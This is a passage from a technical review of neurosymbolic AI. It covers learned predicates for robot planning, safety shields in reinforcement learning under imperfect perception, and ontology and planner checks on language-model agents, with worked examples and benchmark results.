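Pix2pred could not learn a reliable model here without help. It failed to propose key predicates such as HandEmpty. Athalye and colleagues had supplied HandEmpty in their robot tests, which may explain much of the difference between this result and Pix2pred's perfect score on their table task. Supplying the correct predicates was not enough, but adding some correct truth values raised success sharply, so recognizing whether predicates held was a larger obstacle than choosing them.

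On a real robot arm, UniPred scored 0.78 for cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval. Success on the first, second or third attempt earned 1, 1/2 or 1/3 of a point. A person who chose the skills for the same arm scored 0.87 and 0.95. UniPred's remaining failures came mainly from wrong truth values for predicates in states unlike the training data.

### Changes that the agent does not cause

Pix2pred and UniPred attribute every change to one of the robot's skills. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns predicates and also rules for background processes, such as water heating after a robot switches on a kettle, during which the robot could chop vegetables. Each rule specifies what starts the process, what must stay true while it runs, what it changes and how long the change is likely to take. A language model proposes the predicates and rules, and a statistical score favours those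 that explain the observed changes simply.

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated environments. It trained on one or two tasks in each, with one demonstration per task, and could practise between rounds of learning. They then gave it 50 new tasks with more objects and harder goals. It solved nearly all the tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or steering a ball with fans, and over 80 per cent of those that involved boiling water or growing plants.

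A reinforcement learning system did much worse, even with 1,000 times as many interactions. An earlier predicate-learning system also struggled, even though the researchers gave it all the predicates it needed, because its rules could not represent the different delays or some of the conditions that start a process. Agents therefore need rules that can express how the world changes, as well as good predicates.

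ExoPredicator failed some boiling tasks because it learned that water spills when nothing is under the tap, but not that water also spills when the jug under the tap is full. A planner using the learned model could leave the tap running over a full jug and predict no spill.

### Inventing predicates with logic alone

Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, use no neural network or language model. Their agent receives a symbolic description of a simple game and predicts what will change at each step. When it misses a change, it builds new rules from templates such as

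P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Z), R(Z, Y).

The agent invents a predicate when a rule needs an intermediate concept that does not yet have one. It deletes a rule when a change predicted by that rule does not happen.

In a game where the agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava, it settled on 43 clauses by step 23, and 28 of them defined invented predicates. It reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, first succeeded in episode 129. The symbolic model also worked on a larger grid without retraining.

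Much of this advantage comes from the input, because people had already encoded the game as symbols. The method can repair rules and build new concepts from existing symbols, but it does not connect those symbols to sensor data. It also assumes that the agent sees everything and that actions have fixed results. With an unreliable camera, the method could delete a correct rule after a single misreading.

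The agent's invented predicates are easier to audit than pix2pred's because each has an explicit definition that a person can look up instead of relying on a name. For example, a predicate that the agent called p2 corresponds to moving, and the agent reused it in the rules for changing position and for dying in lava. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues give examples of how such predicates match human concepts, but they do not measure the match.

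### Whether the names match what the classifiers detect

The three systems that classify sensor data select predicates that help with planning or prediction. They can therefore keep a predicate with a misleading name as long as it is useful, much as a reasoning shortcut can persist under fixed rules.

In a coffee-making task, pix2pred learned a model with a predicate called CupReceivingLiquid, which becomes true of a cup after the robot has finished pouring and stays true until the robot fills another cup. It behaves like "the most recently filled cup", although its name suggests that liquid is still flowing. In a kitchen task, the learned rule for turning on a burner makes true a predicate that checks whether the burner's recorded height is above 1.59. The planner uses this as a sign that the robot has turned the knob.

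In one version of the burger game, pix2pred represented an empty hand with a visual predicate called empty_hands. In another, it used a threshold on how open the robot's fingers were. The two agree in ordinary play, but they disagree when a real robot closes its fingers and misses the object, because its hand is empty while its fingers are closed. Only unusual cases like this show which property the classifier detects.

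The names of skills and predicates matter more during learning than afterwards. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of skills and known predicates from UniPred's prompts, its success rate on unfamiliar tasks barely changed, falling from 92.3 to 91.9 per cent, but learning took more than three times as long because the language model had fewer clues about which patterns to try. An agent's good performance is therefore little evidence that its predicates are named accurately.

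*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) describes a system that invents a predicate when its current model cannot explain why a skill succeeded in one case and failed in another. To do so, it uses a vision-language model to generate a property that distinguishes the two cases. Because the vision-language model's truth values can be wrong, the system keeps a predicate only if it scores well across all recorded uses of the robot's skills. This test limits the effect of occasional errors, but a useful predicate with a misleading name would still pass.

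A more direct test compares a classifier's output with what the images show. Wang and colleagues did this for two of UniPred's predicates, using 100 real images for each, with new objects and backgrounds. After training on altered copies of the original images, the InBox classifier was right 97 per cent of the time and the HandEmpty classifier 88 per cent. Both names therefore fit fairly well, but HandEmpty's errors matter because a robot needs that predicate whenever it picks something up. Averaging accuracy over all predicates can hide this weakness.

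Athalye and colleagues avoided the same difficulty by supplying the predicates for holding an object and having an empty hand, because Spot's cameras cannot see its hand. The vision-language model also could not reliably tell whether a cup was under a particular valve of the juicer, whatever they named the predicate, so they marked and labelled the correct areas on the table. The classifier may have relied on these marks. If someone later moved the juicer but left the marks in place, the classifier could wrongly classify a cup in a marked area as being under the valve.

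## Shields: rules that block unsafe actions

Developers can also use predicates to forbid actions. This is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A car trained this way would have to crash to learn about collisions, and training would not guarantee that it avoids them afterward. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any action that a formal safety rule forbids in the current state.

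### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". One of their examples is a hot-water tank whose valve must not switch too often:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

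This means a valve that has just closed must stay closed for two more steps. A similar rule covers opening, and two other rules stop the tank from overflowing or running dry. The model contains only what matters for safety, such as an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.

A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to another such state. In the 100-litre tank, the shield does not let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres.

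The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training.

### A car approaching a pedestrian

Suppose a car is some number of cells away from a stationary pedestrian. The car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it can brake, hold or accelerate, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. The rule is G(distance > 0).

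The program works backwards from collisions. At speed 2 and distance 1, even braking moves the car one cell, so it hits the pedestrian. At speed 3, braking moves the car two cells, so it hits the pedestrian from distance 1 or 2. The program marks these three states as dangerous. At speed 3 and distance 3, braking takes the car to speed 2 and distance 1, which is already marked, so the program marks this state too. Another pass finds no more dangerous states, and the program stops. The table shows what the shield allows.

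| Speed | Distance 1 | Distance 2 or 3 | Distance 4 to 6 | Distance 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold | Hold, accelerate | Hold, accelerate | Hold, accelerate |
| 1 | Brake | Brake, hold | Any | Any |
| 2 | Dangerous | Brake | Brake, hold | Any |
| 3 | Dangerous | Dangerous | Brake | Brake, hold |

If the car is at speed 3 and distance 6 and the agent chooses to hold, the shield makes it brake. The car is not yet close to a collision, but holding would take it to speed 3 and distance 3, where it could no longer stop in time.

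### Allowing a small risk

Some environments have no completely safe action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields for models with probabilities. In the version used by Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all possible next states s′,

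where V(s′) is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that the agent can achieve from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows the least risky one.

Suppose the road is icy and braking fails one time in ten, leaving the speed unchanged. A car at speed 1 and distance 3 that starts braking now hits the pedestrian only if braking fails three times in a row, a risk of 0.001. If it holds its speed for one step first, two failures are enough, a risk of 0.01. The shield therefore lets the car hold its speed at distance 3 if the risk threshold is 0.01, but makes it start braking there if the threshold is 0.001.

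Pranger and Könighofer tested these two thresholds in MiniGridSafe, their extension of a popular grid-world library. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal without sliding into lava, and slippery tiles pushed it off course with a probability of 0.1. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times, as expected, since both thresholds permit some risk. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

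In a second task, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and the threshold was 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent well and kept getting caught. These results are averages over five training runs in small grids. The software generated the shield's model directly from each game, so the experiments did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

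### A limit on each action is not a limit on the total

With a threshold of 0.01, the risk over a whole journey can still exceed 0.01. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four steps. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 0.1 risk of disaster. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose safe actions afterwards. An agent that always takes the risky action has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

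Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved a general bound for shields of this kind. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the total risk over n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, always has a permitted action and knows its true state. With λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is about 0.63.

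*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with agents that already respect that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can act safely or take a dangerous action that certainly causes an accident. A robot that would take the dangerous action in only one of the rooms is within the limit. When the robot enters one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the dangerous action in both rooms, a robot that takes it in both has a total risk of 1. If the shield blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a robot that would have taken it only there and was within the limit.

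Heck and colleagues therefore start with a shield that permits no avoidable risk, then add permissions one at a time, checking each time that the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, a shield that checked each action separately let a reward-seeking agent reach a risk of 0.479, while their shield kept the risk at 0.010. In a large drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2, their final shield allowed 73 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 16 per cent for the shield they started from.

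### What a shield guarantees

A shield guarantees safety only if the environment behaves as the model allows and the shield receives the true state. Alshiekh and colleagues build the first condition into their game by letting the agent win if anything happens that the model rules out. The shield is therefore not designed to handle such events.

In the braking example, the table for a dry road lets a car at speed 3 and distance 4 continue, because it can still stop by braking three times. If the road is icy and braking fails one time in ten, the car stops in time with a probability of only 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The shield therefore allows a 27 per cent risk of not stopping in time, even though it followed its rule correctly.

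Errors about the current state have similar effects. If the system overestimates the distance by one cell, a car at speed 3 may be at distance 3 when the shield's estimate is 4. Early experiments avoided this problem. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent received only screen images, but the shield received the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real car has no such source, and its schema may also lack a category for the hazard or no longer match the sensor data.

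Suppose a shield relies on a detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the shield will fail to act in about 10, because the detector has not reported the pedestrian. The learned driving policy might still stop the car, but it may depend on the same detector.

Checking several camera frames can help if the detector's errors are independent. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames would then miss the same person in all three of three frames with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. But if it misses people because they wear dark clothes at night, it may miss the same person in every frame, and the expected number of failures stays at 10. If half of the misses persist in this way, checking three frames reduces the number only to about 5.

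### Conformal shielding

One repair is to have the perception system report every state that it considers plausible. Scarbro and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to decide how many states to include. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a shield that assumes perfect perception.
2. Collect labelled images that the network did not see in training, and record the probability it gives to the true state in each.
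3. Choose a cutoff that the true state's probability reaches in, say, 95 per cent of these images, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
4. In use, list every state whose probability reaches the cutoff, and allow an action only if the original shield allows it in all of them.

If a car at speed 2 might be at distance 3 or 4, the shield allows only braking, because holding is unsafe at distance 3. Sometimes no action is safe in every listed state. For example, an aircraft that might be near either edge of a taxiway has no safe direction to steer. Scarbro and colleagues call such a system stuck and suggest that it could stop, take another reading or alert an operator.

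For a new image from the same distribution as the calibration data, the list contains the true state with at least 95 per cent probability. This guarantee applies to one image at a time, so the probability that every list is correct over a long series of images can be much lower.

The guarantee also does not yet cover the complete system's actions. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing a simulated robot at random on a taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some positions more often than others. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot and recalibrating, but they leave this to future work, along with any bound on total risk under imperfect perception.

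In the simulations, the robot was generally less likely to leave its safe range with a conformal shield than with one that used only the network's single best guess. At 95 per cent coverage, it could also complete more runs. At 99 per cent or more, the lists grew so long that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the single-guess shield.

### Shielding with intervals

A conformal shield uses only the current image and treats every state on its list alike, even if one is far more likely than another. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the history of observations and the probability of each state. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the true state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it.

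The method again starts with a shield for perfect perception. Developers then use labelled data to estimate how often the network gives each output in each true state. Because the data are limited, they calculate an interval for each rate. If a detector missed 10 of 1,000 pedestrians, for example, the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. If it missed 1 of 100, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent.

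All the intervals must contain their true rates at the same time, so each needs a higher confidence level than the whole set. With 16 states and 16 possible outputs, there are 256 rates. An overall confidence of 95 per cent requires about 99.98 per cent for each interval if the allowed error is divided equally.

When the system runs, it keeps a range of probabilities for each state and updates the range after every action and observation. Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, which could be "road clear" and "pedestrian ahead". At first, the probability that the road is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector then reports a clear road. It does so 70 to 90 per cent of the time when the road is clear, and 20 to 40 per cent of the time when there is a pedestrian. In the worst case, the new probability that the road is clear is

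(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and in the best case it is about 0.87. The shield allows an action only if the worst-case probability that the original shield would permit it is at least β. If driving on is safe only when the road is clear, a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it, although the best case would have passed.

Let γ be the lowest probability that an action permitted by the original shield keeps the system in its safe set for one step. Scarbro and Mangal proved that, with the chosen confidence in the data, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

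(βγ)ᴴ.

The proof assumes that the system starts in the safe set, that the shield always permits some action, and that developers know exactly how actions change the state. The bound falls quickly over time. In the taxiing test, with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps was 36 per cent. The system avoided failure in 66 per cent of runs.

The method also assumes that each observation depends only on the current state. This assumption fails if a pedestrian's dark clothes hide them in every frame and the model's state doesn't include clothing. The system would then treat each new "clear road" report as further evidence, and its estimated probability that the road is clear would rise with every frame.

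### What caution costs

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A shield's caution reduces performance more when perception is uncertain, because the shield must then block actions that would have been safe in the true state.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two repairs in simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps. The table also includes a simpler shield that uses the history of observations but replaces each interval with a single estimate and has no comparable guarantee. The columns give percentages of runs.

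| Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5 | 85.5 | 2 |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Intervals, β = 0.9 | 32 | 46 | 22 |
| Single estimates, β = 0.95 | 47 | 15 | 38 |

The conformal shield with 99.5 per cent coverage had the fewest failures, mainly because it stopped most runs. None of the shields made this system fit for use. With perception errors measured on a real taxiing network, the interval shield failed in 25.5 per cent of runs and completed 53 per cent, while a shield with single estimates failed in 36 per cent and completed 63 per cent. Getting stuck can also be harmful. An aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway, but a car on a motorway may not be able to stop safely.

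The benefit of intervals depends on how much the observations reveal about the state. In a pole-balancing task where each observation almost identified the state, the agent completed at least 97 per cent of runs with every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could test, at that shield's best settings. The interval method was too slow to use on that task, which had 82 states, or on a larger one with 344.

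### When conditions differ from the calibration data

After calibration, a system may visit different states, or its perception errors may become more or less common in a given state. These changes affect the two methods differently.

| Change after calibration | Conformal coverage | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| The system visits some states more often | May fall below the stated level | Still holds |
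| Error rates change but stay within the intervals | May fall below the stated level | Still holds |
| Error rates move outside the intervals | May fall below the stated level | No longer guaranteed |

Conformal coverage is an average over the calibration data. Suppose the lists contain the true position 99 per cent of the time near the centre line and 80 per cent of the time near the edge. If 10 per cent of the calibration images come from the edge, overall coverage is 97.1 per cent. A controller that spends half its time near the edge gets only 89.5 per cent with the same network. The interval method avoids this because it estimates error rates separately for each state.

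Neither method protects against an arbitrary change in the error rates. If fog raises the detector's miss rate from 1 to 5 per cent, the new rate lies outside the interval of 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, and the bound no longer applies. The width of an interval depends on the amount of data and not on how much the weather can vary, although Scarbro and Mangal present the intervals as some protection against such changes. If developers collect ten times as many images in clear weather and the detector still misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, the interval narrows to about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The shield then blocks fewer actions, but even lighter fog can invalidate the bound. To cover fog, developers would need to collect labelled images taken in fog or deliberately widen the intervals.

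## Ontologies and planners in language-model and robot agents

A shield checks single actions against a model of the environment. In an agent built around a language model, a program gives the language model a goal and a list of commands, runs the command that the language model writes, and adds the result to the next prompt. Developers can add rules or other symbolic components at several points in this loop, including points before a shield's check.

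### Input, plan and output

*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) distinguishes symbols that act on a model's input, on its reasoning process and on its output. In the driving example, a developer could put the stopping rule in the prompt, making it part of the input. A planner could use the rule to exclude every plan in which the car drives at a pedestrian. A checker could reject a finished "go" command if a pedestrian is present.

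A rule in the prompt is only text, and the model may not follow it. A system that uses an ontology only as prompt text is not a hybrid by the criterion of Mättas and colleagues. A planner or checker applies the rule directly, so it can guarantee validity.

According to Tuan and Sanyal, companies mostly use ontologies on the input side. Their example is FAOS, a platform for business agents that Tuan developed. FAOS also limits which tools an agent can find and requires human approval for sensitive operations, but at the time of the study it did not check answers against its ontology. They propose such a check, under which an answer a is valid if O ⊭ ¬a, meaning that the ontology O does not entail that a is false. This test is lenient under the open-world assumption, since any statement about ice would pass if the ontology had no axioms about ice. The check also requires a program to translate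 each answer into logic, which Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge is prone to error.

### Plain text against a structured ontology

Tuan and Sanyal tested how much an ontology helps when an agent receives it in the prompt. They wrote 50 tasks, ten for each of five industries, on terminology, business metrics, regulations and the priorities of particular job roles. Three language models attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.

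| Industry | No added knowledge | Plain text | Structured ontology | Ontology and quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Banking in Vietnam | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Insurance in Vietnam | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

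The ontology raised scores by 0.28 and 0.29 in the Vietnamese industries, compared with an average of 0.12 in the other three. Tuan and Sanyal conclude that an ontology is most useful where the model's training data cover a subject poorly.

The structured format had no clear advantage over plain text. For the main model, the two did not differ significantly on any of the study's four measures. For Gemma 4, one of the other models, the ontology was significantly better at keeping answers in line with a job role. The plain text was unusually good because Tuan and Sanyal took it from the same documents as the ontology and selected eight paragraphs per industry. Ordinary document search would probably supply less relevant text.

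The small lead of plain text is also uncertain. The quality check in the last column scored answers and flagged weak ones but did not change them, so differences between the last two columns are due to chance. These differences reach 0.08 in financial technology and 0.03 on average, while the average gap between text and ontology is only 0.06.

The ontology lowered scores on some well-known facts. The score for a question about PCI-DSS, a security standard for card payments, fell from 1.00 to 0.42. The score for a question about the combined ratio, an insurer's claims and expenses as a share of its premiums, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added material displaces what the model already knows. But plain text scored 1.00 and 0.93 on these two questions, so extra material alone cannot explain the drops. The PCI-DSS drop may be partly chance, since the condition with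 the quality check scored 0.89 using the same ontology. The combined-ratio drop is more convincing because the score in that condition was similarly low, at 0.51.

### Who graded the answers

Claude Sonnet 4 also graded all the answers, using reference answers that came from the ontology. For example, metric accuracy depended on whether the figures in an answer lay within the ranges that the ontology defines. An agent with the ontology or the matching text could therefore see the platform's benchmarks, while an agent without them had to guess. If the ontology contained an outdated threshold, an agent would get full marks for repeating it and lose them for giving the correct value. The scores therefore measure agreement with the ontology, which is closer to validity than to accuracy.

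A model that grades its own answers may favour its own style, but that would affect all four conditions, and the main gains also appeared when Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 4 wrote the answers and Claude graded them. No human expert checked the grades, which is a more serious problem. Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which experts and model graders agreed only 64 to 68 per cent of the time on specialist tasks. They estimate that 35 per cent disagreement would reduce the ontology's gain in metric accuracy from 0.37 to 0.24. This scales the gain down by 35 per cent, assuming that grading errors are equally common in every condition. However, a grader that rewards the ontology's wording would make more errors in favour of agents that had read it.

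### Checking an action before it runs

Even an agent that has learned a correct rule may break it. In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in Mars, a survival game with altered rules. They compared their agent, OntoAct, with IfR, which writes the rules it learns in plain language. Both had learned some of the same resource requirements for making and placing objects. IfR still broke these requirements in 20 of 107 commands. OntoAct's language model broke them in 70 of its 245 first proposals, but a program caught all 70 before they ran.

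Lee and colleagues also built a benchmark, Tacit-FLE, in which an agent must find a hidden fault in a simulated factory from the video game Factorio. The agent gets old maintenance records and a limited number of turns, which it can use to inspect units, wait, replace a unit or refill a storage container. OntoAct handles such a task in five steps.

People define the schema in advance. It specifies the types of object, such as Storage and Machine, the relations between them, such as feeds(Storage, Machine), and the properties the agent can read, such as stock. It also specifies the forms an axiom can take.

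**Proposed axioms.** A language model reads the records and proposes facts and general patterns. In one example, machine m1 had stopped, the storage that supplied it, s1, was empty, and no new material was arriving. Refilling s1 solved the problem. The language model proposes the fact feeds(s1, m1) and a pattern for any storage s and machine m:

stopped(m) ∧ feeds(s, m) ∧ stock(s) = 0 ∧ inflow(s) = 0 → s may be the cause, so refill s.

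**Admission tests.** A program checks that each proposal fits the schema and cites a real record. For a repair pattern, at least one cited incident must show the claimed link between symptom and cause. If none does, the language model can revise the pattern once before the program discards it. A single incident can be enough, so the program may admit a pattern that does not hold in general.

**Three-valued checks.** Suppose machine m2 has stopped and storage s2 supplies it. The language model proposes that s2 is the cause. The program uses current readings to mark each condition true, false or unknown.

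| Stock of s2 | New material | Status of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not yet inspected | Open |
| 0 | None arriving | Confirmed |
| 0 | Arriving | Refuted |
| 5 | Not yet inspected | Refuted |

The hypothesis is refuted if any condition is false and confirmed only when all are true. A missing reading leaves the hypothesis open, whereas pix2pred, the predicate-learning system, would treat "unknown" as false. "Confirmed" means only that the readings fit the pattern, and another fault could produce the same readings.

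The program approves refilling s2 only if a confirmed hypothesis recommends that repair and all its conditions still hold. It rejects replacing s2 or refilling an unrelated storage, and sends the language model the conditions that failed or remain unknown. Inspections don't require a confirmed hypothesis, so the agent can keep gathering evidence. If a repair runs and the fault remains, the program marks the hypothesis as refuted.

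The block is weaker than a shield because an unsupported repair can still run. The language model gets two proposals per turn, and the second goes to the component that executes commands even if the proposal is unsupported. Lee and colleagues describe the checker as a step towards auditability, not a safety guarantee.

### Results on the factory benchmark

The table shows the percentage of faults each agent repaired using the language model GPT-5.6 Luna with extended reasoning switched off. ReAct is a plain agent that writes a short thought before each action and has no access to the old records. WALL-E and NeSyC are hybrids that check actions against learned rules.

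| Agent | Small (28 tasks) | Medium (36 tasks) | Large (40 tasks) | Failed repairs per large task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoAct | 78.6 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 1.6 |
| IfR | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17.8 |
| ReAct | 39.3 | 52.8 | 45.0 | 16.1 |
| WALL-E | 10.7 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 14.9 |
| NeSyC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of OntoAct's lead over IfR came from tasks in which the agent had to combine several records. For example, one log might show that machine B stopped after A failed, and another that C stopped after B failed. The agent must infer that a stoppage at C could start at A. Across the three scales, OntoAct solved 31 of 44 such tasks and IfR solved 13. Of the 60 other tasks, OntoAct solved 57 and IfR solved 55. Explicit relations therefore helped most on tasks that required combining records, as d'Avila Garcez's argument about chains of rules implies.

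OntoAct kept its lead when tested with stronger language models. On the medium tasks, OntoAct solved 97 per cent and IfR 86 per cent when Luna used extended reasoning. With GPT-5.6 Terra, OntoAct solved every task and IfR 67 per cent. These results provide no evidence that better models make the ontology unnecessary, although both models are older than the best current ones.

Lee and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the agent. They generated the factories and the records from the same specification, so the records are tidier than real maintenance logs. OntoAct's hand-written schema already contained the types of component and connection that matter in these factories. A real plant might have faults that the schema cannot represent, and Lee and colleagues leave learning or extending a schema to future work.

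OntoAct also did well on two benchmarks that other groups built. It completed 132 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 129 for WALL-E. In seven altered versions of the game Mars, it averaged 15.9 out of 100, compared with 10.6 for the next-best agent. When the game changed in three ways at once, every agent scored below 2.

In the Mars runs, the checks also depended on the agent having learned the relevant rule. OntoAct issued 781 commands to make or place something, and 363 of them lacked the necessary resources. The agent had learned a resource rule for only 159 of the 781 commands, and none of those 159 lacked resources.

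### Why two hybrids did worse than a plain agent

NeSyC turns past experience into logical rules and uses a solver to search for a complete plan. If the solver finds none, the agent waits. On the small and medium tasks, 47 of the solver's 64 initial attempts produced no plan and the other 17 produced only an instruction to wait. The agent waited on all 3,000 turns.

Lee and colleagues found a likely reason in Mars, where NeSyC also spent most of its time waiting. Some of its rules were too strict. One required a certain tool for every action, although only one kind of action needed it. NeSyC revises its rules after the environment rejects a command, which never happens while it only waits. The waiting also explains why NeSyC made no failed repairs in the factories.

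WALL-E did act, but its rules predict whether an action can be carried out, which was of little help because a working machine can usually be replaced as easily as a faulty one. In one case, WALL-E's language model predicted that replacing a locomotive would fail. None of the rules ruled out the replacement, so the model changed its prediction and WALL-E went ahead, although the locomotive had not caused the fault. Over 104 tasks, WALL-E made 633 repairs to units that were not at fault and that it had already tried to repair, compared with 13 for OntoAct. In ALFWorld, where knowing which actions are possible is more useful, WALL-E solved 96 per cent of the tasks.

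Lee and colleagues rebuilt both systems for these tests, so the original developers might get better results. The failures still show that a formally correct check can be useless if it tests something other than what the task requires.

### Planning from what a robot has seen

OntoAct chooses one action at a time. A planner instead looks for a whole sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Most planners use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which people describe each action by its preconditions and effects. If a state s is the set of facts that are currently true, an action a is possible when

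pre(a) ⊆ s,

and it leads to the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) those it makes true. Taking an apple from a fridge might require Open(fridge) and Inside(apple, fridge). The action would then delete Inside(apple, fridge) and add Holding(apple).

A planner needs an accurate list of facts to start from. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that explores to collect these facts before it plans. A vision-language model uses camera images to choose where the agent goes and what it opens. The model may send the agent to look for an apple in the fridge because apples are often there, but a program records Inside(apple, fridge) only after views from several positions support it or the agent has successfully handled the apple.

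In the planning stage, a language model writes the plan piece by piece, and a program removes every continuation that could not form a possible action. If the fridge is closed, the model can write "open the fridge" but not "take the apple from the fridge". A tree search then compares plans, using standard estimates of how far each one ends from the goal.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, on two sets of simulated household tasks. The numbers after Qwen3.5 are billions of parameters.

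| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, Qwen3.5 4B | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Hybrid, Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Acting directly from images, Qwen3.5 27B | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Acting directly from images, Gemini-3-Flash | 91.0 | 50.8 |
| Extended reasoning from the recorded facts, Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0 | 16.9 |

The last row shows that this model planned poorly without help, even with good facts. On ALFWorld, the 27B model solved 32 per cent of tasks when the program only removed impossible actions, 29 per cent when it only used the search, and 95.5 per cent when it did both. Removing impossible actions keeps a plan valid, but the search is needed to find one that achieves the goal.

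Every plan is valid under the PDDL model, but a plan works in the simulator only if that model and the recorded facts are correct. Averaged over the three model sizes tested, all failures in VirtualHome and about four-fifths of those in ALFWorld came from the exploration stage. In a typical case, the agent overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop. The agent also completes its plan before acting and does not revise it, so the plan could fail if someone moved the apple after the exploration.

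The hybrid had an advantage over the direct agents because it used an exact model of each action's effects. It also received its goals from the benchmarks' own symbolic descriptions, so it did not have to interpret a spoken request. The main comparison does not include an ordinary planner working from the same recorded facts, so it is unclear how much the language model contributes to the planning stage.

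### How symbolic is NS-VLA?

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a symbolic layer to such a network. It uses a grammar with seven verbs to split an instruction into steps. For example, "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes picking up the bowl, placing it in the drawer and closing the drawer. A pointer tracks the current step, and the network receives that step with the full instruction.

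The pointer moves to the next step when a small neural classifier predicts that the current step is complete and a rule is also satisfied. For picking up, the rule requires the gripper to be closed with its fingers still apart, which suggests that it is holding something. For placing, the rule requires a grasp and then a release. For opening, closing, pushing and switching, the rule is always satisfied, so the pointer moves based on the classifier alone.

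With five demonstrations per task to learn from, NS-VLA succeeded on 76.5 per cent of tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 71.2 per cent for the original network without the additions. More than half of the difference came from the long tasks, where the original network's results varied greatly between training runs. On a real robot arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the original network in 40.

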